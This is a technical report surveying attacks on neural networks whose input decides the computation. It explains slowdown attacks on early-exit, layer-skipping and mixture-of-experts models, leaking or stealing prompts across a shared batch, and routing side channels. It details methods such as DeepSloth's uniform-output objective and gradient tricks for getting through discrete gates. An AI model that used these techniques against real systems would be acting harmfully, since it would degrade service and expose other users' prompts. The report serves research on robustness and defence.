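# Security of neural networks whose input decides which computations run

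## How an input comes to choose its own computation

A neural network passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers to produce an output, such as a label or the next word. In the simplest design, every input of a given size goes through the same operations, so a photograph of a blank wall takes as much computation to classify as one of a crowded street. Many current networks instead stop early on easy inputs, discard parts of the input, use only some of their weights, or pass the request to another network. This is called input-dependent computation because the content of the input determines which of these happens. It saves a great deal of computation, but it also gives anyone who can shape the input some control over what the system computes and the resources it uses. Someone who can observe the system running may also learn something about the input.

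A fixed network computes y = f(x), where x is the input and y the output. An input-dependent network computes y = f(x, r(x)), where r(x) is the route, meaning the set of layers, experts, tokens or models that the system uses for x. The system determines the route from x, usually from intermediate values in the computation. A gate is the component that turns such a value into a choice to run, skip, keep, drop or stop. *Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same notation, in which a compute policy π(x) maps an image to a pattern of kept and removed computation, and C(x) is the resulting cost. Because the output depends on x both directly and through the route, a change to x can change the output, the route, or both.

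In this report, an input has a route through a network only if its content causes some operation to be skipped. A longer text takes more computation in any network, but this does not count because it depends on size rather than content. Weighting parts of the network differently for different inputs is not enough either. Han, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Dynamic Neural Networks* that older "soft" designs scale the output of each branch by an input-dependent weight but still run every branch, so they save no computation.

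### Six forms of the route

The simplest form is early exit. The designer attaches small classifiers to intermediate layers, and the network stops at the first one whose confidence passes a threshold. Suppose a network has twelve layers, an extra classifier after the fourth, and a threshold of 0.9. A sharp picture of a cat scores 0.95 there, so the network returns "cat" without running the last eight layers. A blurred picture scores 0.6 and continues to the fifth layer. Designers often set the threshold by hand, but *Conditional computation in neural networks* (2024) also describes a version in which each exit has an additional output, trained to decide when to stop, and the network stops when that output passes 0.5.

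Layer skipping instead leaves out layers from the middle of the network. Han and colleagues give the next layer's input as G(x)·F(x) + x, where x is now the current internal value, F is the layer and G is a gate that outputs 0 or 1. When G outputs 0, x passes through unchanged. If a network has four such layers and their gates output 1, 0, 1, 1 for an image, the network skips the second layer and runs the other three.

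Transformers, the architecture behind most language models and many vision models, cut their input into tokens, which are pieces of text or square patches of an image. The computation needed to compare tokens grows with the square of their number, so dropping uninformative tokens saves work. One vision system, A-ViT, gives each token a halting score between 0 and 1 at every layer and stops processing the token once its running total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.99, a patch of empty sky that scores 0.5 per layer halts after two layers, while a patch of a face that scores 0.1 per layer halts after ten. Goyal and colleagues note that large uniform regions tend to halt early and cluttered ones late.

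A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and uses a few of them for each token. A gate that chooses among several experts or several models is called a router. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) write the layer's output for a token z as the sum of gᵢ(z)·eᵢ(z) over all experts in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, where eᵢ is an expert and gᵢ is the weight the router assigns to it. Most implementations then keep only the k highest weights, which is called top-k selection. If four experts receive 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and k is 2, only the first two run. The gap between the lowest selected weight and the highest rejected one, here 0.1, is the routing margin, and it determines how easily the choice flips. Mixtral-8×7B, an openly available language model, has eight experts per layer and sends each token to two of them, so it uses 12.9 billion of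 its 46.7 billion parameters per token.

A language model generates one token per pass through the network and stops when it produces a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a configured limit. A yes-or-no question may take five passes, and a request for an essay may take nine hundred. The route here is the number of passes, which the input affects indirectly, through the text the model has written so far.

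Finally, a system may choose between whole models. Big/little-Net, which Han and colleagues describe, runs a small image classifier first and accepts its answer if the gap between the two highest class scores exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the system accepts the answer if those scores are 0.70 and 0.20, but if they are 0.45 and 0.40 it sends the image to a larger network, which reuses none of the small one's computation. A phone or sensor uses the same arrangement when it answers the confident cases itself and forwards the uncertain ones to a data centre.

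### Why designers accept a variable cost

An early-exit network saves computation on average, but not on every input. Suppose 80% of ordinary inputs exit after a quarter of the work and the other 20% run in full. The average computation is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4 of the fixed network's, but the maximum is still 1, plus a little for the gates. The 60% saving therefore depends on the mix of inputs, and an attacker who makes every input run in full cancels it, multiplying the average computation by 2.5. Hardware sized for the full computation can handle this load, though it loses the energy saving, while hardware sized for the average falls behind.

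Goyal and colleagues call a model efficiency-vulnerable when a perceptually small change to the input can make it use nearly as many resources as the full, "dense" computation while the answer stays acceptable. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) add in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that an adaptive system under sustained hostile load may use as many resources as the fixed network it replaced, or more.

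How much an input can increase computation depends on the mechanism. In text generation, the maximum output length is a setting that can be far above the length of an ordinary answer, so an input can add much more computation than it can in an early-exit network. Top-k routing allows almost no increase per token, because k is fixed and every token uses the same number of experts. An MoE layer gives designers a larger model for a given amount of computation per token. The input controls which experts run, and this becomes a problem when many tokens select the same expert, particularly if the implementation sets an expert capacity, a limit on how many tokens one expert may process at a time.

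### Goals, positions and access

Security engineers traditionally sort harms into three kinds, a division that Gu and colleagues take from the taxonomy of NIST, the US standards institute. Attacks on integrity produce wrong answers, attacks on availability cause delay or cost, and attacks on confidentiality extract private data. Neural network researchers took up availability late. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) dates the change to the "sponge" inputs that Shumailov and colleagues designed to make a model use as much energy and time as possible.

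Inputs that raise computation, delay or energy use are slowdown attacks, whether or not the answer changes. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2025), in *Exploiting Efficiency Vulnerabilities in Dynamic Deep Learning Systems*, define the search for one as an optimisation problem:

maximise C(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where δ is the attacker's change to the input and ε a bound that keeps the change inconspicuous. This is the familiar search for an input that fools a classifier, with cost in place of error as the objective. A successful δ may leave the answer intact, in which case a monitor that checks only accuracy sees nothing wrong.

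Someone who supplies all or part of x can influence the route that request takes. The attacker need not have sent the request, because x also includes any web page or document that a victim's system retrieves. The victim's system then does any extra work that results.

An attacker may also be able to change another user's route if the server processes their requests together. Servers process requests in batches to increase throughput, and a batch often contains requests from different users. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) explains that in a network without MoE layers, the computations for one input in a batch cannot affect those for another. They can when experts have limited capacity, because tokens from different users then compete for places. The formula becomes y = f(x, r(x, b)), where b is everything else in the batch, and an attacker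 who controls part of b can alter y without changing x. Hayes and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy setting, where their inputs changed the model's answer to another user's arithmetic question.

If two inputs take different routes, and the routes produce different running times, packet sizes or hardware activity, an observer can learn about the input without changing anything. An unintended source of information like this is a side channel. *MoEcho* (2025) treats the router as the vulnerable component because the pattern of active experts depends on the text, and a program that shares hardware with the model can detect that pattern.

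Attackers' positions and goals can occur in any combination. In the batch attack by Yona and colleagues, for example, the attacker steals a prompt by disturbing the victim's route and observing the effect on the output of the attacker's own request.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker can see. A white-box attacker can see the model's weights and internal values, and can use them to calculate how each small change to the input would move each gate. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, although Rathnasuriya and Yang also allow this attacker to measure running time or energy. Grey-box access falls between the two and usually means that the attacker knows the architecture but not the exact weights. These labels don't reliably indicate how realistic an attack is. The attacker in Hayes and colleagues' main experiment is black-box, yet sees the model's raw scores for possible next tokens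 and controls the order of requests in the batch, which an ordinary customer of a chat service does not.

Most of the early evidence comes from white-box attacks. Of the 19 works on attacks during normal operation that Brachemi Meftah and colleagues tabulate, three include a black-box attack, and six more report white-box attacks that carry over to other architectures. According to Gu and colleagues, black-box methods have since become more important, including some that use only response time as feedback.

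### Two comparisons with older computer security

Gu and colleagues describe slowdown attacks as a specialised form of algorithmic-complexity denial of service. In an ordinary denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends more traffic than the server can handle. In an algorithmic-complexity attack, the attacker sends a few well-formed requests that require a lot of computation. The standard example is an attack on a hash table, which stores items in buckets and finds them quickly as long as they are spread evenly. An attacker who picks items that all fall into one bucket makes every lookup search a long list.

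The comparison applies well to how the attack works. The hostile request has an ordinary size, so it passes filters on request rate and payload, and the damage happens inside the computation. For this reason, Gu and colleagues match a hostile input with benign inputs of the same visible size before they describe an effect as amplification. Part of the remedy also applies, namely a work budget, which is an enforced upper limit on the work that a compute-heavy stage may accept.

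The comparison with hash tables holds less well for scale. Items that collide in a hash table make the total work grow with the square of their number. An early-exit network can at most run all its layers, so the attacker's gain is limited to the ratio of full to average computation, 2.5 in the example above. In text generation, computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. The worst case is also less certain for neural networks. A hash table's worst case can be derived from the algorithm, but most experiments on neural networks search for inputs that require a lot of computation, so Gu and colleagues reserve the term "worst case" for a maximum that has been proven or exhaustively established. Defenses differ as well, because capping the layers or tokens a network may use can change its answer, whereas a programmer can usually replace a bad hash function without changing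 what the program returns.

The other comparison, from Hayes and colleagues, is between present-day model serving and early time-sharing computers, which many people used at once. Sharing made better use of expensive machines, but it forced designers to control access and isolate each user's private data. The cost of accelerators now pushes operators of large models towards the same kind of sharing.

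The comparison with a time-shared computer describes users' needs well. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) defines the requirement as non-interference, meaning that each user's output must depend only on that user's own input. Programs on a time-shared computer mostly have no need to interact, and a leak between them is a fault in the isolation. In an MoE layer with limited capacity, however, the interaction is part of the function the layer computes, so an operating system that isolates programs perfectly would not remove it. The designer has to change the routing rule or change which users share a batch. The newer problem looks easier in one respect, because the control flow of these models is far more constrained than that of general software. This allows the paper's method to track ownership labels through a model's computation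 and formally prove that a batch keeps its users apart.

The time-sharing comparison also applies to fewer systems than it may seem to. Mixtral's default implementation sets no capacity limit, and Hayes and colleagues had to add one to make it vulnerable. Yona and colleagues call their own attacker's capabilities unrealistic. A phone that runs a model only for its owner has no other users to protect. For delay, however, the comparison applies to any shared server, with or without experts, because one user's computationally heavy request can keep the others waiting.

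### How the surveys classify the attacks

The older classification sorts networks rather than attacks. Han and colleagues divide adaptive architectures by depth (exiting early or skipping layers), width (running only parts of a layer) and routing (choosing among several paths through a larger network). *ERDE* (2025) still uses this division and places mixture of experts under width.

The most influential scheme for classifying attacks so far comes from *SoK* (Rathnasuriya, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review from the USENIX Security conference. It sorts attacks by what the input can inflate: the computation within one pass, the number of passes, or the number of outputs that later stages must handle. Attacks on early exit, layer skipping and token selection increase the computation within one pass, while attacks on the stopping rule for text increase the number of passes. An attack that makes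 an object detector report hundreds of phantom objects increases the number of outputs, which adds work for the tracking software that processes them. Rathnasuriya and Yang later added a category for gates at the entrance of a system, which covers the choice between a model that needs little computation and one that needs more. *AESOP* (2026) applies the original three categories to pipelines of several models.

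Brachemi Meftah and colleagues instead extend the usual taxonomy of adversarial attacks, sorting them by the attacker's objective (accuracy, privacy, or energy and latency), access to the model, control over training, and timing (during training or in use). This makes slowdown attacks easy to compare with other attacks on neural networks, but it groups an early-exit attack with an attack on text length if both are white-box.

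Gu and colleagues distinguish the bottleneck, which makes a computation use excessive resources, from the delivery channel, through which the attacker reaches it. A crafted prompt, a poisoned document, manipulated training data and a flipped bit in memory can all keep a language model from stopping. These are four channels to the same bottleneck, and a limit on output length bounds the computation in every case. This division is more useful for a defender because the bottleneck indicates where to put the limit and the channel indicates where to look for the attacker.

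Coverage has also shifted quickly between these schemes. In 2025 Rathnasuriya and colleagues found that most attacks targeted the computation within one pass, often under white-box assumptions and on small datasets, and Rathnasuriya and Yang wrote that nobody had yet systematically examined mixture-of-experts models under this threat. The 2026 survey by Gu and colleagues already lists several attacks on expert routing, along with attacks on reasoning models, shared schedulers and software agents. It treats timing leaks as a neighbouring problem because an observer does not need to add any work. Its categories, like those of the *SoK* review, concern resource use, so neither has a natural place for an attack that gives another user a wrong answer without using extra resources.

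## Why a small change in the input can switch the route

A small change in the input usually shifts a gate's scores slightly without changing its choice. But if a score is close to the boundary where the choice changes, the same small change can switch the route. A switch is harder to cause when the score is farther from that boundary, and its effect depends on how differently the network behaves on the new route.

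### The routing margin

The simplest gate compares one score s with a threshold τ. The route stays the same if s changes by less than |s − τ|. For example, the cat picture that scored 0.95 against an exit threshold of 0.9 still exits early if its score falls by less than 0.05.

In top-k selection the scores compete with each other instead. Sort them from highest to lowest as s₍₁₎ ≥ s₍₂₎ ≥ … ≥ s₍E₎, where E is the number of experts. The routing margin is then

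γ = s₍ₖ₎ − s₍ₖ₊₁₎.

Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, prove that the selected set stays the same if every score changes by less than γ/2. They study how the routers of different layers relate to each other, not attacks, but the result holds whatever causes the scores to change. For any selected expert i and rejected expert j, sᵢ − sⱼ ≥ γ. If their scores change by Δᵢ and Δⱼ, the new gap is at least γ − |Δᵢ| − |Δⱼ|, which is more than γ − γ/2 − γ/2 = 0, so expert i still scores higher than expert j.

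The factor of one half is there because both scores can move towards each other. With the earlier weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and k = 2, the margin is 0.1. If the second weight falls by 0.04 to 0.26 and the third rises by 0.04 to 0.24, the selection stays the same. If each moves by 0.06 instead, to 0.24 and 0.26, the third expert replaces the second. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since raising all the scores by the same amount, however large, doesn't change the selection. Labzin and colleagues measure the margin on the raw scores, before the softmax function converts them into weights that sum to one. Weights of 0.3 and 0.2 correspond to a raw gap of about 0.41, so the margin and the movement have to be measured on the same scale.

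Most routers compute a raw score as wᵢ·h, where h is the internal value that reaches the router and wᵢ is a list of learned numbers for expert i. A change e in h then moves each score by at most ‖wᵢ‖·‖e‖, and the route is safe as long as

‖e‖ < γ / (2 maxᵢ ‖wᵢ‖).

If the margin is 0.4 and the longest wᵢ has length 2, any change in h shorter than 0.1 does not change the route. Certified routing, a defence discussed later, starts from this inequality.

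An attacker, however, can change h only indirectly, by changing the pixels or words. If the layers before the router magnify distances by at most a factor L, the safe distance in the input is the safe distance in h divided by L. For a router deep in the network there may be no such L, because h shifts abruptly when an earlier gate switches. The guarantee therefore holds only up to the first switch. In text, unlike in images, an attacker must replace whole tokens and so cannot make arbitrarily small changes.

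### How far the output jumps

Suppose the input is a single number x, the router's scores for two experts are x and −x, and only the expert with the higher score runs. The first expert returns x + 2 and the second returns x − 2. Each expert's output changes by the same amount as x, so neither expert amplifies a small change in the input.

At x = 0.001 the scores are 0.001 and −0.001, so the first expert runs and the output is 2.001. At x = −0.001 the second expert runs and the output is −2.001. Changing x by 0.002 therefore changes the output by 4.002, about two thousand times as much. With either expert alone, the output would change by only 0.002. If a positive output means "accept" and a negative one means "reject", this step changes the answer from accept to reject. The margin at the starting point was 0.002, so the stability condition guarantees that the route stays the same while x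 moves by less than 0.001, which is the distance to the boundary.

The output jumps because the experts return different outputs. If the second expert returned x + 1.9 instead, crossing the boundary would change the output by only about 0.1. Selecting several experts also makes the jump smaller. When two experts tie for the last place among the k selected, switching between them changes the output by p·(fᵢ − fⱼ), where fᵢ and fⱼ are their outputs and p is the weight given to that place. The k weights sum to one and p is the smallest of them, so p is at most 1/k, or one half when k is 2.

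### The Lipschitz bound

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a distance. If it is L, then inputs a distance d apart give outputs at most L·d apart, and a model with a small L forces an attacker to make larger changes. A network with top-k selection generally has no finite Lipschitz constant, because of the jumps. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, therefore analyse a smooth version in which every expert runs:

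f(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ(x)·fᵢ(x),

where the weights pᵢ(x) are the softmax of the scores wᵢ·x. They prove that

L_f ≤ maxᵢ Lᵢ + supₓ ‖Σᵢ pᵢ(x)·fᵢ(x)·(wᵢ − w̄(x))‖,

where Lᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of expert i, "sup" means the largest value over all inputs, and w̄(x) = Σⱼ pⱼ(x)·wⱼ is the weighted average of the router's vectors. The two terms come from the product rule of calculus. When x moves, the output changes partly because each expert's own answer changes, which gives the first term, and partly because the mixture of experts changes, which gives the second.

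With two experts, the router term is the size of p₁p₂·(f₁ − f₂)·(w₁ − w₂). At a tie, p₁p₂ is ¼. When the router gives one expert 99% of the weight, p₁p₂ is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. The router term therefore dominates when the two experts are nearly tied and their outputs are very different. If one expert gets nearly all the weight or the outputs are similar, the expert term is larger.

In the example above, the experts differ by 4 and the router's weights by 2, so at x = 0 the router term of the smooth version is ¼ × 4 × 2 = 2. Adding the expert term of 1 gives a slope of 3. Multiplying all scores by 100 makes the routing sharper and raises the slope to 201. As this factor grows, the smooth version approaches top-1 selection and the bound goes to infinity. The result therefore gives no guarantee for the sparse models that people deploy, but it shows that the experts' disagreement near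 the boundary is the quantity to examine.

The expert term can favour MoE models. Puigcerver and colleagues compare linear experts, each assigned a fixed part of the training data, with one linear model trained on all of it. If the data falls into E groups that lie in mutually perpendicular directions, and each group has its own expert, the experts can have a Lipschitz constant smaller than the single model's by a factor of √E, or about 5.7 with 32 experts. This is because the single model has to combine all the experts' solutions in one set of weights. The advantage shrinks as the groups overlap, and it can reverse. For example, if there are two groups that are mirror images of each other and have the same labels, the single model's best solution is to output zero everywhere, which is perfectly stable but useless. Images and deep experts do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so it gives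 a reason why MoE models might be more robust but does not prove that they are.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, split the sensitivity in the same way. They divide the gap between the scores of the correct class and its nearest rival by Σᵢ (rᵢMᵢ + aᵢLᵢ), where aᵢ is the weight of expert i, rᵢ measures how fast that weight can change, Mᵢ is the expert's largest output, and Lᵢ measures how fast that output can change. They claim that the answer cannot change within the resulting distance. However, their proof is incomplete because it limits how far the correct class's score can fall but ignores that the rival's can rise. With scores of 0.6 and 0.4, a fall of 0.15 is smaller than the gap of 0.2, but if the rival gains what the correct class loses, the scores become 0.45 and 0.55. The stated distance can therefore be too large, by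 roughly a factor of two. The theorem also assumes that the router's weights change at a limited rate, so it does not cover the top-1 router used in the paper's experiments.

### Optimising through a discrete choice

The standard white-box attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and, after each one, brings the result back within the permitted distance ε of the original input.

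A discrete choice breaks this procedure because the choice's derivative is zero everywhere except at the boundary, where it is undefined. If the first expert in the example is changed to 2 − x and the attack starts again at x = 0.001, an attacker who wants a low output sees a slope of −1 and increases x, moving away from the boundary. With a budget of 0.01, this lowers the output from 1.999 to 1.989, although a step of 0.002 in the other direction would have produced −2.001. The attack fails, and an evaluator might conclude that the model is robust. Many implementations multiply an expert's output by its routing weight, which lets some gradient reach the router. That gradient shows how the current expert's weight changes, but not what a different expert would return.

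To get a useful gradient, an attacker can replace the threshold with a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−(s−τ)/T)), or replace top-k selection with a weighted average of all the experts. The attacker then computes the input change on this smooth substitute and tries it on the real model. A small T imitates the real gate closely but gives almost no gradient away from the boundary, while a large T gives a gradient everywhere but for a gate that behaves differently. A variant, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the real gate and uses the smooth one only to compute the gradient. Because the raw scores also have useful gradients, an attacker can target the route directly by minimising s₍ₖ₎ − s₍ₖ₊₁₎ until the two experts swap ranks. Slowdown attacks on early-exit networks use the same methods.

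In another approach, the attacker follows only the gradient of the route that the original input takes. This gradient is exact until the input crosses a boundary between routes. After that, it is the gradient of a computation that the system no longer runs.

Black-box search works without computing derivatives. An attacker who sees output probabilities can estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time and recording the difference. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, each estimate takes about 3,000 queries. If a change crosses a boundary between routes, the recorded difference includes the resulting jump in the output. Random search is simpler, since the attacker tries random changes and keeps those that help. Both methods query the complete system, so they account for route changes automatically, but they need many queries.

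*Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (Jung and Lau, 2026) illustrates how much the choice of attack method can affect a reported result. Its system sends an image to a committee of 16 classifiers and accepts the committee's answer if its members largely agree. Otherwise four specialists answer. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the routed system kept 63.02% accuracy under a strong version of the PGD attack, while a plain average of all the same classifiers kept 23.95%. But the attack used the exact gradient of the whole predictor for the average and held the initial route fixed for the routed system. The final images went through the real gate, so 63.02% is a correct measurement on those images, but other images within the same perturbation budget may lower accuracy further.

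A second test by Jung and Lau removes this difference. They made hostile images against an outside model and gave the same images to both systems. The order reversed, with 89.31% for the average and 86.06% for the routed system. That attack was much weaker, so this result is also inconclusive. Jung and Lau say that the 63.02% is no guarantee about the worst case, and that attacks with a smooth gate and attacks that query the full system still need to be done.

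### Is the router the weak point?

Puigcerver and colleagues found a sparse image classifier harder to fool than a dense one, in which every input uses all the weights, even though sparse models can jump at their boundaries. The dense model was ViT-B/32. The sparse one, V-MoE-B/32, replaces every second feed-forward layer with 32 experts and uses two per token. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the dense model misclassified 19.3% of unaltered images and the MoE model 17.8%. Under PGD with 40 steps, the MoE model still had the lower error over a wide range of perturbation sizes. It also had the lower error after adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, although both models then misclassified about half of the unaltered ones.

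The MoE model uses more computation per image than the dense one, 12.4 billion operations compared with 8.9 billion. However, a larger dense model that roughly matched the MoE model's performance used 17.9 billion, so the MoE model was still more robust for the amount of computation.

These attacks maximised classification error and did not target the router, but they still changed many routes. For each token, Puigcerver and colleagues divided the number of experts used both before and after the attack by the number used at either time. Their rate of change is one minus the average of this ratio, so a token that swaps one of its two experts counts as a change of two thirds. In the first MoE layer they examined, PGD raised the rate to nearly 0.2 at most. AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size and ran for 100 steps, raised it to about 0.5, the rate expected if three quarters of the tokens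 had swapped one expert. The MoE model still kept its advantage. Puigcerver and colleagues infer that experts on either side of a boundary return similar outputs near it, which would keep the router term of their bound small. After training on ImageNet, models with more than two experts were all about equally robust, which gives this inference some support.

They also tried an attack that targeted the router more directly. During training, designers add a penalty for sending too many tokens to the same expert, and this attack maximised that penalty together with the classification error. It gave no significant advantage. But the penalty only measures how evenly tokens are spread across the experts. An attacker who wants a wrong answer would look for the particular expert that gives it, which maximising the imbalance does not do.

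A more recent paper, *FaceMoE* (Narayan and Patel, 2026), goes further and concludes that the router itself is insensitive to adversarial noise. It describes a system for recognising faces in low-resolution images, with three experts per layer, two of which process each token. Narayan and Patel attacked the system with FGSM, PGD and a third gradient attack, MIM. Each expert's share of tokens stayed between 32.6% and 34.6%, and the system's first match was the right person in 73.4% to 74.9% of cases, compared with 76.2% without an attack.

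The shares do not support that conclusion, because they could stay the same even if every token moved to a different expert. The training also includes a penalty that pushes the shares towards equality. In another test by Narayan and Patel, blur heavy enough to reduce accuracy on one face dataset from 99.75% to 76.53% moved the largest share only to 37%, so the shares change little even when the image changes drastically. Narayan and Patel do not describe the attacks as aimed at the router, and they give no perturbation size with these results. Their test of deliberately switching the experts is more informative. The rate of correct first matches fell from 76.2% to 69.7%, so misrouting does reduce accuracy in that system, but only moderately.

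Only Zhang and colleagues attacked the router and the experts separately. Their CIFAR-10 model has four experts, each a complete image classifier (a ResNet18), and a single-layer router that selects one of them. They attacked the router by searching for a change to the image that alters the routing weights while the experts still receive the original image. They attacked the experts by freezing the routing weights at their original values and giving only the experts the altered image. In both cases, they then tested the altered image on the complete model. They repeated the experiment on TinyImageNet, which has more classes, with small vision transformers as experts. Each colour value could change by at most 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 2 out of 255 on TinyImageNet. The table gives the remaining accuracy. AutoAttack is a standard set of several attacks.

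| Target of the attack | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | TinyImageNet, PGD | TinyImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.14% | 92.14% | 82.05% | 82.05% |
| Whole model | 52.54% | 14.25% | 34.53% | 14.24% |
| Experts | 3.11% | 2.95% | 29.21% | 26.11% |
| Router | 54.67% | 55.20% | 59.00% | 58.95% |

In the standard model, the experts are far more fragile than the router, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the experts' greater complexity. The router attack, as they define it, can only exploit answers that some expert already gives on the original image, so if all four experts classify that image correctly, there is no wrong answer for it to exploit. Some of the damage may also come from the experts' own errors on the altered image rather than from rerouting, because they receive that image in the final test too.

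The table also shows that a single attack can greatly overstate a model's robustness. PGD against the whole CIFAR-10 model left its accuracy at 52.54%. But images made to fool the experts, within the same budget, also count as attacks on the whole model, so its real accuracy under attack is at most 2.95%. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure robustness by the lowest figure. A smooth substitute, in which all four experts contributed to the gradient, reduced the 52.54% only to 46.02%. The attack on the experts freezes the routing weights, which is in effect the fixed-branch method. Jung and Lau had reason to distrust that method, but it was by far the strongest here, possibly because PGD on the whole model keeps switching between experts and has to start afresh with each. No single way of handling the gate is reliably the strongest, so a careful evaluator has to try several and report the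 lowest accuracy.

Ordinary adversarial training can leave a model vulnerable to attacks on its router and experts together. On CIFAR-10, the model trained this way kept 73.85% accuracy when PGD targeted the experts and 78.91% when it targeted the router, but only 53.74% when it targeted the whole model. Zhang and colleagues explain that the attack can push an image to an expert that training has left weak. They add a penalty when the router's second-ranked expert answers differently on the attacked and original images. This raised accuracy under the whole-model attack to 69.09%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly, from 79.08% to 77.81%. The gain is consistent with the Lipschitz bound, since an image near a routing boundary is most likely to switch to the second-ranked expert.

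Training one part can still weaken the other. *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that making the experts robust improved the model as a whole but reduced the robustness of a router that earlier training had protected. With the remedy proposed by Zhang and colleagues, the model's accuracy was 57.86% under AutoAttack aimed at the experts and 54.84% under AutoAttack aimed at the router, so the router was no longer the stronger part. The difference is small, and the model starts from a lower accuracy on unaltered images (75.92%).

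## Forcing early-exit and layer-skipping networks to run in full

To make an early-exit network run all its layers, an attacker has to keep the confidence below the threshold at every exit. In a layer-skipping network, the attacker has to raise the gate's output for every skippable layer to its threshold.

### What the two tests save

An exit assigns a probability pⱼ to each of the m possible labels. Some networks stop when the largest probability exceeds a threshold. Others stop when the entropy, −Σⱼ pⱼ·log pⱼ, falls below a threshold. Entropy is 0 when one label has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log m, when all labels are equally likely. Designers tune these thresholds to trade accuracy for speed. *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) introduced the slowdown attack DeepSloth. Its experiments used the thresholds that saved the most computation while giving up at most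 5% of a model's best accuracy, and were repeated with a limit of 15%.

*GradAuto*, by Pan, Zheng and colleagues, describes a small gating network that computes a value G between 0 and 1 for a skippable layer. The layer runs if G reaches a threshold τ, such as 0.5. Some networks have a gate for each channel (one of the parallel filters within a layer), so the input also decides how much of each layer runs.

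Suppose an early-exit network has exits at 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 of the full computation, and 70%, 20% and 10% of ordinary inputs stop at them. The average input then uses 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 of the full computation. An attack that sends every input to the last exit raises this to 1, about 2.3 times as much. If an attack defeats only the first exit, and those inputs stop at the second, the average is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64, about 1.5 times the ordinary average.

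These factors apply only when every input is hostile. If hostile inputs make up a tenth of the traffic, the average rises only to 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.487, an increase of 13%. The attacker therefore has to control much of the traffic, or target a system where a single slow answer matters.

### DeepSloth: making every exit unsure

Hong and colleagues first tried existing attacks that cause misclassification, and these often made the networks faster. One of them maximised the average error of all the exits of a ResNet-56 image classifier. The classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87% to 1%, but images left the network earlier. The attack had made the early exits confident in wrong answers, and the network stops at an exit that is confident enough, whether or not its answer is correct.

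DeepSloth therefore aims for uncertainty. For an image x and a change v, it minimises

J(v) = Σᵢ L(Fᵢ(x + v), u),

where Fᵢ is the output of exit i and u is the uniform distribution, which gives every label the probability 1/m. L is the cross-entropy between the two, −(1/m)·Σⱼ log pⱼ. With ten labels, an exit that gives one label 0.91 and each of the others 0.01 contributes about 4.15 to the sum. A completely flat output contributes log 10, about 2.30, which is the minimum. The derivative of the loss with respect to the raw score of label j is pⱼ − 1/m. Here that is 0.81 for the leading label and −0.09 for each of the others, so a step that reduces the loss lowers the leader and raises the rest.

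The attack takes 30 steps of projected gradient descent. In each step it runs the network to the end regardless of the exits' confidence, adds up the losses, and moves every colour value by 0.002 in the direction that reduces the sum. It then brings the image back within 0.03 of the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack does not differentiate through the decision to stop, so it avoids the difficulty that discrete choices cause for attacks on routers. The attacker does not need to know the thresholds, because a flat output has the lowest possible confidence and the highest possible entropy, and so fails any useful test of either.

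Hong and colleagues compare networks by their efficacy, which is the area under a curve that plots the fraction of images that have left the network against the fraction of the full computation used. In the three-exit example, the curve's height is 0 up to 0.3 of the full computation, 0.7 from 0.3 to 0.6, and 0.9 from 0.6 to 1. The area is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.57, which is one minus the average fraction of computation used, 0.43. Hong and colleagues join the measured points with sloping lines instead of steps, so their figures only approximately equal one minus this average.

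The table gives efficacy on CIFAR-10 with the 5% thresholds, and accuracy in brackets. MSDNet was designed around its exits, while the other three are ordinary image classifiers with exits added.

| Network | Exits | Unaltered images | Separate change for each image | One change for all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet | 6 | 0.89 (85%) | 0.06 (17%) | 0.85 (65%) |
| VGG-16 | 14 | 0.77 (88%) | 0.01 (13%) | 0.62 (65%) |
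| MobileNet | 14 | 0.83 (87%) | 0.01 (12%) | 0.73 (61%) |
| ResNet-56 | 27 | 0.52 (87%) | 0.00 (19%) | 0.35 (63%) |

When the attacker makes a separate change for each image, the network runs in full on nearly every one. VGG-16's average computation rises from roughly 23% to 99% of the full amount. Accuracy also collapses, which the attack doesn't aim for and a user would notice. The attacker can prevent this by replacing u with a nearly flat distribution that slightly favours the correct label, which left VGG-16 with 81% accuracy and an efficacy of 0.02.

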